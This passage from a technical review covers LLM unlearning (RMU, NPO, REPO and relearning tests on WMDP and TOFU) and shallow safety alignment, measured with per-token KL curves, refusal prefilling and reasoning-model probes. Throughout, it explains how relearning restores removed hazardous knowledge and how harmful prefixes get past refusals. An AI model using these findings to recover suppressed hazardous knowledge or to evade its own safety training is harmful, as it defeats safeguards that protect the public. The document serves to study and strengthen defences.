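Here h(t) is the residual-stream vector at token t, h₀(t) is the same vector in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, c sets the length of the target vector, and α weights the second term. The first term pushes the vector at every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless target, and the second keeps the vectors for other text where they were.

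Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) first described the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, under the name CUT. That version pushed activations in a direction calculated as the difference between the model's state when told it was a novice in the subject and its state when told it was an expert. Training changed only the chosen layer and the two before it.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as moving the representations of all hazardous text to nearly a single point, so the later layers receive little information that distinguishes one question from another. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), the logits become more random, and the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers with low confidence. Gradient ascent and NPO instead lower the probability of the particular tokens in the forget set. *SoK* classes RMU as a method meant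 only to suppress knowledge, but Li and colleagues present their version as removing it.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks appear in much of this research:

- TOFU, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, created, teaches a model 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then tests whether it can forget some authors and behave like a model that never learned about them.
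- MUSE, from Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, measures six properties, including word-for-word recall, privacy and general ability, after a model unlearns news articles or the Harry Potter books.
- WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, with about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry by the count in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

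On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with a retain loss was the only method that made the model forget a tenth of the authors, as judged by a statistical test, while preserving most of its ability. The test did not detect a difference from a model trained without those authors, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The model's answers about those authors were fluent but wrong.

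The MUSE results were less favourable. Most of the eight methods reduced recall, but all but one had severe privacy leakage, which lets an outsider detect that the model had trained on the text. NPO was among the best at reducing recall, but it sharply reduced the model's general ability. Lee, Huang and colleagues concluded that the methods were not ready for real use.

On WMDP, where guessing gives 25 percent, CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B from 65.5 to 29.3 percent in biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent in cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent overall, but it fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Linear probes did little better than chance at finding the answers inside the unlearned model, so Li and colleagues inferred that CUT had not merely hidden them.

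### Holding out facts that nobody could guess

Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test in which the retraining can't simply teach the forgotten facts again. It starts from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should look the same as they would have if the true year had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In formal terms, the mutual information between the answer Y and the unlearned weights U(θ) is zero:

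I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can directly calculate how much information about unlearned facts remains in a large model's weights, so researchers estimate it with a retraining test. They choose facts that the model knows and that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all of these facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. If accuracy on the held-out facts recovers, the model can't have learned them from the retraining, so the information must still have been in the weights, and retraining only reversed whatever kept the model from using it.

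As a control, the researchers tested whether the facts were independent by retraining a model on four-fifths of a set of random birthdays it had never seen. Its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of knowledge from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and groups of MMLU subjects with little in common. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, each adjusted so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5 percent. After retraining, the unlearned models' accuracy on the held-out facts was at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. On the historical years, accuracy after retraining remained high even when much stronger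 unlearning with RMU had reduced accuracy on retained material to 25 percent.

The 88 percent is a share of the original model's accuracy, and a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original scored 65 percent, for example, the unlearned model would score 57 percent. That is about 80 percent of the way from guessing to the original score, so the unlearned model would still have most of the knowledge.

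The results were different for facts taught by fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then made it unlearn them, recovery was below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so a good score on it may be weak evidence that a method can remove biology knowledge learned in pretraining.

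Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they were sure was hidden. They taught birthdays to the first half of a network's layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some of them. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35 percent, and the test brought it back to 83 percent. A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence of removal than a high one would be of hiding, because if a method hid every fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not release the others. The test also can't cover skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

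### Newer methods on the same test

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with RMU and several newer methods. MLP Breaking trains the MLP layers to give outputs unrelated to their original ones. CIR removes from each update the directions that many texts share. MCU, the researchers' own method, excludes such directions from the loss. The table shows accuracy in percent.

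| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The original model scored 64.0 percent in biology and 57.6 percent in cybersecurity. With all three techniques combined, the biology score stayed close to guessing even after retraining, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 65.1 to 64.5 percent. RMU cut MMLU accuracy to 45.5 percent in the biology experiment. Most of the improvement came from CIR, an earlier method by other researchers, and a smaller part came from MCU.

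Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the model's activations. On the forget set, activations vary mainly along a few directions that most of the texts share. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the activations along these directions, and retraining on similar text moves them back. By their approximation, which treats training as linear, the share recovered along a direction with variance σ² after T steps is

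recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where c is a constant. If training reverses 90 percent of the change along one direction, it reverses only 2.3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Changes along the less common directions should therefore last longer. They might last because the knowledge is gone or because this kind of retraining can't reach it, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

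Other recent results are mixed on whether further training restores forgotten knowledge. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), models that had answered none of the forgotten questions correctly got more than 60 percent right in the worst case after retraining on a small, separate part of the forget set. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that relearning raised the WMDP biology accuracy of a model treated with NPO from 26 to 51 percent, while a hardened version of NPO resisted relearning better. With JensUn++, a method introduced in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), forgotten knowledge did not return after further training on harmless material.

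A rise in accuracy after relearning doesn't always mean that hidden knowledge has come back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr-7B model that gradient ascent had ruined. Relearning raised its score on the hazardous questions by about 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26 to 55 percent, because the training had partly repaired the model. In the same study, models unlearned with the methods that looked best before relearning tended to regain the most accuracy on the hazardous questions afterward.

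### Comparison with a model that never knew

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked the diagnostic tests on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. Kaleem taught each model the birth cities of invented people, then trained a comparison version that never saw some of those facts. Another version learned all the facts and then unlearned some while its lower layers stayed frozen, so the facts had to remain in those layers. Asking questions couldn't distinguish this version from the comparison version, but both probes and relearning could.

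The two tests gave different results on real unlearning methods. Probes found no more trace of the facts after NPO or RMU than in a model that had never learned them, yet the unlearned models relearned faster. When one person was chosen at random from each model, the gain from relearning was larger in the unlearned model 58 to 69 percent of the time for NPO and 82 percent for RMU, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The evidence for NPO is modest, and Kaleem ran relearning on only one never-taught model for each comparison. Still, a probe's failure to find facts is not enough to establish that they were removed, which weakens the inference Li and colleagues drew from their own failed probe.

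The output probabilities differed much more. In GPT-2, the average log-probability of the correct city was −9.0 in the model that had never learned it, but −33 and −36 in the two models treated with NPO. Some of this was general damage, since the log-probabilities also fell for people none of the models had been taught about. But the drop was larger for the forgotten people, as expected from a loss that is lowest at zero probability. This larger drop may reveal only that someone trained the model to forget a person, not which city is correct, because the probabilities of other cities may have fallen too.

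### REPO

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to combine preference data with removal. Their method, REPO, uses the same kind of pairs as DPO, a harmless and a toxic continuation of one prompt. A small extra network, the discriminator, reads the model's last residual-stream vector at every token and guesses which continuation the token came from. The discriminator trains to guess correctly while the language model trains to make it fail. The language model minimises

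L_REPO = α × L_keep − (1 − α) × L_guess

L_keep is the average KL(P_ref‖P) over the tokens of harmless text, and keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original ones. L_guess is the discriminator's error on both continuations, and the minus sign makes the model's loss fall as that error rises. α sets the balance between the two terms.

If the last vectors for toxic text match those for harmless text, the next-token distributions match too, so toxic text no longer makes further toxic text more likely. DPO, by contrast, leaves the toxic value vectors in place. REPO changed the weights more than DPO did, and it changed the activations of the neurons most closely tied to toxicity far more.

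The researchers then fine-tuned the treated models briefly on toxic examples. The table gives average toxicity scores on a separate set of prompts.

| Method | GPT-2 medium, treated | GPT-2 medium, relearned | Gemma-2B, treated | Gemma-2B, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |

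The original scores were 0.513 for GPT-2 and 0.486 for Gemma. Relearning therefore undid 29 percent of REPO's improvement in GPT-2 and 46 percent of DPO's. In Gemma, the figures were 15 and 25 percent. REPO resisted relearning better in both models, but by less than one would expect if it erased the behaviour and DPO merely hid it. The difference was greater against an attack that optimised the prompt, which raised the toxicity score of the DPO-trained GPT-2 to 0.660 but left that of the REPO-trained model at 0.208. In Gemma, DPO also resisted that attack well, with a score of 0.269.

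Even if one discriminator fails, a more powerful one might still succeed. In GPT-2 small, replacing the two-layer discriminator with a single-layer one raised the toxicity score after training from 0.191 to 0.240, so the discriminator's strength matters. All these tests concern toxic language. A model can avoid insults by treating toxic text like harmless text, but it is unclear what harmless text should stand in for technical knowledge of pathogens, or whether the method would erase such knowledge.

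### Whether unlearning is worth doing

Li and colleagues argue for unlearning mainly in models that a company runs on its own servers. A jailbreak can't extract information that the model doesn't contain, and the company could still give approved researchers access to the original version. Outsiders can't freely retrain such a model, so making the knowledge hard to reach may be enough, and Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not strictly require removing it.

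Models can still reveal hazardous knowledge after unlearning. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people used hand-written jailbreaks to extract such knowledge from models treated with RMU, although many automated attacks had failed. Repeated sampling can also reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in a single answer. Unlearning also disadvantages legitimate users, especially in cybersecurity, where Li and colleagues warn that it may harm defenders as much as attackers.

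The case for unlearning is much weaker for published weights, because anyone can retrain them. After unlearning with RMU or gradient difference, retraining restored most of the pretrained knowledge that researchers tested. The combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU is a real advance, but it has been tested far less, and mostly against the kind of retraining it was designed to resist. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but a model that scores low after unlearning may still have nearly all of the knowledge.

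## Measuring how far into an answer safety training reaches

Researchers use retraining tests to find what remains in a model's weights. Another method, which needs less computation, is to give the base model and the aligned model the same text and measure how far apart their next-token distributions are at each position. On harmful answers, the first models compared this way differed mostly at the first few tokens, a pattern called shallow alignment. A newer Llama model shows the same pattern. But the difference also shrinks with position on ordinary requests, so the pattern is not specific to safety.

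### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that alignment changes a model rather little came before the measurements. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human raters found its answers as good or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 percent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

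The results on safety were weaker. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

The evidence is also indirect, because the success of a small training set does not show what changed inside the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for leaving terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. It adds that supporters have relied on three separate findings, namely that a few examples, changes to a few parameters, or a good prompt can be enough. One of these could hold for a given behaviour when another does not.

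### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared an aligned model's token choices with those of its base model. They had the aligned model answer 1,000 requests by greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and recorded how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent.

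The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", but they also included words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed. The KL divergence between the models fell as the answer went on, and soon after the fifth token the aligned model's choice was, on average, among the base model's top five. *Nudging* (2024) applied a similar test to larger models, including Llama-2-70B and Gemma-2-27B, and found that disagreement was most common where the base model was uncertain.

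These percentages overstate how similar the two models' answers would be. If their most likely tokens matched 77.7 percent of the time, independently at each position, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row less than 1 percent of the time. The base model also predicts each token from the aligned model's preceding text, so a single changed word near the start, such as "Sorry", can redirect the whole answer and still count as only one disagreement.

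Another problem is that an aligned model usually refuses harmful requests, so this method compares how the two models continue a refusal. It doesn't show what either model would do partway through a harmful answer.

### The curve on harmful answers

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, therefore used harmful answers as the text. They took 330 harmful requests in 11 categories from the HEx-PHI benchmark and paired each with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. For each position k in an answer, they computed

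D(k) = KL(P_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁))

Here x is the request and y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the part of the fixed answer before position k. Both models make their predictions from the same words because neither generates any text. Plotting D(k) against k gives the per-token KL curve.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the aligned model's next-token predictions differed from the base model's much more at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than at later ones, where the two models' predictions were similar. Accordingly, once an answer had begun harmfully, the chance that the aligned model would continue it rose from near zero to more than half.

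*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar curve for Llama-3.1-8B, with the divergence starting at about 1.8 and falling to about 0.5.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, formally defined shallow alignment by two conditions. Up to some early position, the model closely matches the intended safe answers. Beyond some later position, its next-token distribution is almost the same as the base model's. Real models meet the second condition only approximately, since a divergence of 0.5 is well above zero.

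Qi and colleagues describe the curve as evidence that alignment spends most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens. The metaphor is useful but loose, because the KL penalty in RLHF applies to answers that the model itself writes during training, and an aligned model hardly ever writes these harmful ones. Changing its predictions deep inside them would have added almost nothing to the penalty. The low later values show that training mostly left those predictions unchanged, but not that the penalty was the reason.

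### A rare answer with an unchanged continuation

Training can make a whole answer rare by changing only its start, as in the earlier "Sure thing" example. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, completes it with probability 0.9. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009.

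The harmful answer is now 500 times rarer, but given its first token, the rest is as likely as before. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the first token has probability zero and the rest, given that token, has probability one. The harmful answer is then impossible, even though training has not changed the probability of anything after the first token.

Training could produce the same probability for the whole answer by leaving the start at 0.5 and cutting the continuation to 0.0018. That probability cannot distinguish the two models, but the per-token curve can, because it would peak at a different place in each.

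The height of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose the only alternative to the harmful opening is a refusal. Cutting the probability of the harmful opening from 0.5 to 0.001 gives a KL divergence of 0.685 at the first token. Cutting it to one in a million would make the harmful opening another thousand times rarer but raise the divergence only to 0.693. With the aligned model as the first distribution, the KL divergence mainly reflects the tokens that this model favours, so it barely changes when harmful tokens that are already rare become rarer.

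### Starting a base model with a refusal

Qi and colleagues also tested how much of a refusal the base model could already produce. They fixed the first words of its answer, let it write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge the result. The table gives the percentage of the 330 requests that received a harmful answer.

| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
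| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without a fixed opening, the aligned Llama model gave harmful answers to 0 percent of requests and the aligned Gemma model to 2.1 percent. A base model that starts with the longest phrase is therefore about as safe as the aligned model. This makes sense because in ordinary text, a person who starts by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it, and a base model learns that pattern in pretraining.

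Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making such openings likely. The aligned models rely on them heavily. Llama's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 percent of the requests, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" for 96.7 percent.

The experiment shows that a few opening tokens can be enough to prevent most harmful answers. It doesn't show that training changed only those tokens, a claim that depends on the KL curve. With the shorter openings, up to 16 percent of answers were still harmful, so the first two words of a refusal don't fully determine the rest of the answer.

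*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a related experiment in which an aligned model influenced Llama-3.1-8B's choice of tokens at the start of each answer. Influencing the first three tokens raised the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 30.4 to 92.7 percent. Continuing past the sixth token added only about 4 percentage points on two sets of harmful requests. However, the test counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, which usually come at the start of an answer, so the results were probably biased towards early tokens. The method also made the model refuse more harmless requests, raising its refusal rate on one set from 5.6 to 40.0 percent.

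### Retraining only the output matrix

Safety training can also be superficial in a second sense, by changing only the last step of the model's computation. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a change could achieve. They froze all the transformer layers of the Llama-2 base models and retrained only the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final vector into logits, to reproduce the chat models' next-token distributions. They call what the base models gain this way superficial knowledge, because the change affects which token the model picks but not how its layers process the text.

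The table compares the base models, the versions with a retrained matrix and the full chat models. All figures are percentages.

| Test | 7B base | 7B retrained | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B retrained | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 66 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct maths answers | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34 | 66 | 68 | 23 | 55 | 71 |

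The new matrix reproduced the entire safety gain, and a separate toxicity score also fell to zero. Across the two model sizes, the matrix reproduced 58 percent of the gain in maths and 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness. In one example, the retrained 7B or 13B model's answer had the same step-by-step layout as the chat model's but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context, though they write that they don't fully understand it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier work on alignment suggested.

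The matrix also worked best early in the answer. It reduced the base model's divergence from the chat model almost to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but left a larger gap later.

The 100 percent safety result was measured only on direct harmful requests that made no attempt to get around the safeguards. The training data also included 421 questions from AdvBench, the benchmark that supplied the safety test, and a standard refusal is much easier to copy than a correct calculation. Still, the retrained models refused harmful requests and attempted maths problems, so the frozen layers must already have distinguished the two at least roughly. The new matrix only had to turn that distinction into a refusal.

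The comparison also counts against a simple reading of *LIMA*, because a small set of good answers will not necessarily make a model refuse harmful requests, even if a small change to the model is enough to do so. When Chen and colleagues used *LIMA*'s approach on the same base models, the share of harmful answers rose from 66 to 84 percent in the 7B model and from 80 to 82 percent in the 13B model. This is probably because nearly all of the 1,000 examples teach a model to do what the user asks.

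Superficial knowledge can also transfer between models. In a variant that uses only the base model's highest logits, a correction learned from the 7B models reduced harmful answers in the 13B base model from 80 percent to zero. The correction must therefore capture a pattern that both sizes share.

### What the curve leaves out

The per-token curve follows one fixed answer to each request, written by a different model. The aligned model might phrase a harmful answer differently, or begin to help and then stop. Low divergence on the fixed answer doesn't rule out higher divergence on the answers the aligned model might write itself.

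A chat model differs from its base model in much more than safety, because it has also learned to follow instructions, address a user and format its answers. Lin and colleagues saw the divergence between the two models shrink over the course of an answer on a general mix of requests, so part of the early peak on harmful answers probably reflects ordinary chat style. Separating the effect of safety training from that of chat style requires comparing harmful and harmless text.

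Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured" tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. At the first three positions, they counted 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. From about the fifteenth position, the counts were 35 and 25. The higher counts in harmful contexts suggest that something specific to harmful requests adds to the general effect of chat training. But they compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with the chat version of Llama 3, an earlier release, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with alignment.

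Later tokens are usually easier to predict, which also complicates the measurement. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to each next token in prewritten answers to 256 harmful requests. For both refusals and harmful answers, it rose sharply after the first positions and settled at around 0.5. If two models both give the same next token a fairly high probability, their distributions can't differ much. The curve would therefore probably decline somewhat for almost any pair of related models. Whether this predictability also causes shallow alignment is a separate question.

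A model can also have a high KL divergence from its base model without being any safer, for example if it switches from "Sure" to "Certainly". Most of the common base-favoured tokens that Bach and colleagues found were punctuation, formatting and ordinary words rather than explicitly harmful content.

They found that a larger divergence could accompany safer behaviour. When they penalised tokens favoured by the base model throughout each answer, the divergence rose to about 10 at the start and 6 later on. In a test where answers had already begun badly, the share that turned out harmful fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, with little loss on most general tests. Because the penalty applied at every position, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the later positions.

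Qi and colleagues acknowledge that shallow alignment doesn't explain every vulnerability. For instance, a model may fail to detect that a disguised request is harmful, and the curve on a fixed harmful answer would not show this failure.

### Newer models and reasoning models

Computing the curve requires the full output probabilities of both the aligned model and its base model. Outsiders generally can't get these for closed models. The direct measurements on harmful answers described so far come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

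For other models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The further a harmful answer had gone, the less often the models refused to continue, although some kept refusing further into the answer than others.

The same researchers found that the open models still held the information needed to refuse. A simple classifier distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5 percent accuracy when given the model's internal state at a marker inserted into the answer, but it was much less accurate when given the state at the last word the model had written. A model can therefore retain a clear internal signal of harm at positions where its output shows little effect of safety training.

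Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the answer, which complicates the idea of the "first few tokens". Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave a copy of Qwen3-0.6B an extra safety instruction and compared its predictions with those of the same model without the instruction. On 500 harmful requests, the divergence between the two peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after the thirtieth. It was especially large for words that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here". Because the two copies had identical weights, the result shows where an instruction changes the model's predictions, and safety training may have changed them in different places.

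Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that whether a reasoning model would refuse or comply was fairly predictable before any visible thinking. In models from the gpt-oss, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families, a classifier that read the internal state at the first token predicted the outcome with about 88 percent balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50. *First Token Matters* (2026) also traces safety failures in reasoning models to the first token they generate. Predictability at the first token does not prove that the outcome is settled by then, because the classifier may partly detect how harmful the request looks, which affects the model's decision whenever it makes it.

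In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse. In several poorly aligned models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1, this score stayed high during the thinking and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. When the researchers disabled a small set of attention heads that lowered the score, the attack success rate fell below 10 percent, which is good evidence that the drop helps cause the failures.

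The two findings can both be true, because a classifier at the first token could learn to recognise the requests on which a refusal will later break down. But the late drop means that measuring only the start of a reasoning model's output could miss where its safety fails. Writing out a chain of thought does not make a model unsafe in general. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 13 model families and found that the three safest models were all reasoning models, while distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 were less safe than the models they came from.

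The position of the peak can also depend on how a model has learned to respond. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to help. This model diverged from an unaligned counterpart throughout the assessment, and the divergence peaked near the decision instead of at the first few tokens. The divergence then gradually shrank, so the training had shifted its effect later in the response without extending it through the rest of the answer.

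## Why safety training concentrates on the first tokens

Safety training uses whole answers but mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens. The simplest explanation is that models almost never train on a refusal that starts late. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues mathematically that a token affects training only if it changes how harmful the answer will be. Lyu and colleagues give a different mathematical argument, that training has little effect on tokens the model already expects. Both are probably partly right, but their proofs rely on assumptions that real models don't meet.

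### Refusals come first in the data

Qi and colleagues, who measured the per-token KL curve on harmful answers, attribute this concentration to what models train on. People who write demonstrations for SFT don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so the model has no examples of this to learn from. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so training rarely has a chance to correct what would follow one.

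*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) calls this pattern refusal position bias. On 800 adversarial requests, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct refused 478 times within the first five tokens and only twice after that. For the 70B version, the counts were 441 and 2. These counts come from the models' answers, not from Meta's training data, so they are indirect evidence of a bias in that data.

Models may also tie refusal to a particular place in the text. Markers in a chat model's input show where its turn begins, and a standard refusal comes directly after them. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues detected an internal signal of harm at markers inserted into the text, yet models carry on with harmful answers despite this signal. The tie between refusal and position could explain why.

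Adding harmful answers to the training data isn't enough to fix this. DPO already trains on rejected answers, but its loss depends only on each answer's total log-probability, so making the first token much less likely can lower the loss with little change to later tokens. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* compares DPO on LLaMA3-70B with training that teaches the model to switch to a refusal at any point in the same harmful answers. DPO helped against most attacks, but not against one in which the harmful content appears only partway through. Training the model to switch cut that attack's success rate from 86.0 to 21.5 percent.

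### Harm information and the harm horizon

Young's account starts from a harm score between 0 and 1 for every finished answer. The conditional expected harm is the average score over all the ways the model might finish an answer, given its first t tokens:

h_t = E[Harm | y₁ … y_t]

Before the model writes anything, h₀ is the average harm of its answers to the request. After the last token, h_t is simply the harm of the finished answer. Each token changes the expectation by Δ_t = h_t − h_{t−1}. These changes average to zero, because h_{t−1} is already an average over the possible next tokens. The harm information at a position is the average squared change:

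I_t = E[Δ_t²]

The sum of harm information over all positions equals the variance of harm across the model's answers. The harm horizon is the last position where harm information is above zero, so the choice of tokens after it doesn't affect how harmful the answer is.

Suppose the first token is harmful with probability 0.3 and settles the matter. Then h₀ is 0.3 and h₁ is either 1 or 0, so

I₁ = 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

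I₂ = 0

The harm horizon is the first token. Now suppose the second token can still rescue a harmful start half the time. Then h₀ is 0.15 and h₁ is either 0.5 or 0, which gives

I₁ = 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.15² = 0.0525

I₂ = 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075

More than half of the harm information now lies at the second token.

### The zero-gradient theorem

To lower the average harm, training follows its gradient, which a standard identity gives as

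∇E[Harm] = E[Harm × ∇ ln P(y)]

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and its harm is h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …, so multiplying out pairs every change Δ_s with every position t. Nearly all of these terms average to zero. If s comes before t, Δ_s is already fixed when the model picks token t, and ∇ ln P(y_t) averages to zero over the possible tokens because their probabilities always sum to one. If s comes after t, Δ_s itself averages to zero. The term with h₀ disappears for the same reason as the earlier changes. Only s = t is left, so position t contributes

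G_t = E[Cov(h_t, ∇ ln P(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}))]

The covariance measures whether the tokens that a weight makes more likely are also the ones that lead to more harm. Beyond the harm horizon, h_t is the same whichever token comes next, so the covariance is zero and those positions contribute nothing to the gradient. This is the zero-gradient theorem. Young also shows that a position's contribution shrinks at least as fast as the square root of I_t, provided the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its weights is bounded.

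In the example, let one logit at each position control the choice between the harmful token and the safe one. If the first token alone determines whether the output is harmful, the gradients for the two logits are 0.21 and 0. If the second token can still prevent harm, they are 0.105 and 0.075, so training would at first act on both. But the second gradient is proportional to the chance of a harmful start, and once training has cut that chance from 0.3 to 0.001, the gradient falls to 0.00025. This illustrates Qi and colleagues' point about RLHF that the model so rarely writes a harmful start that training hardly changes its choice of second token, even though that token could still prevent harm.

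### Whether shallow alignment is optimal

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and that better optimisation or more data would not change it. This conclusion depends heavily on the harm horizon being short.

With harm as a negative reward and λ as its weight relative to the KL penalty, the exact solution for RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(−λ × Harm) and rescales. If the first token determines how harmful an answer is, all continuations of a harmful start are equally harmful, so training doesn't change their relative probabilities and Young's conclusion holds.

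With λ = 6, training would cut the probability of the harmful first token from 0.3 to about 0.001. With the same λ, if the second token can still rescue the answer, the optimal model would rescue 99.8 percent of harmful starts, up from 50 percent. Even if the base model rescued only 1 percent, the optimal model would rescue about 80 percent. So the optimum is not shallow when later tokens can still change the harm. A likelier cause of shallow training is that it stops far short of the optimum because harmful starts so seldom occur.

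Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a harmful start always has some chance of turning into a refusal. An exact horizon can exist only if the harm score ignores the later tokens. A reward model might come close to this by giving the same low score to answers that are harmful throughout and answers that start harmfully but end in a refusal. Whether real reward models do this is an empirical question that Young's paper, which contains no experiments, doesn't address.

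The horizon also describes only answers the model writes by itself. In an adversarial test of two chat models by Lyu and colleagues, more than 75 percent of answers that began as refusals turned harmful partway through. A safe start therefore doesn't guarantee a safe answer when someone else supplies part of the text.

### Small changes and shared weights

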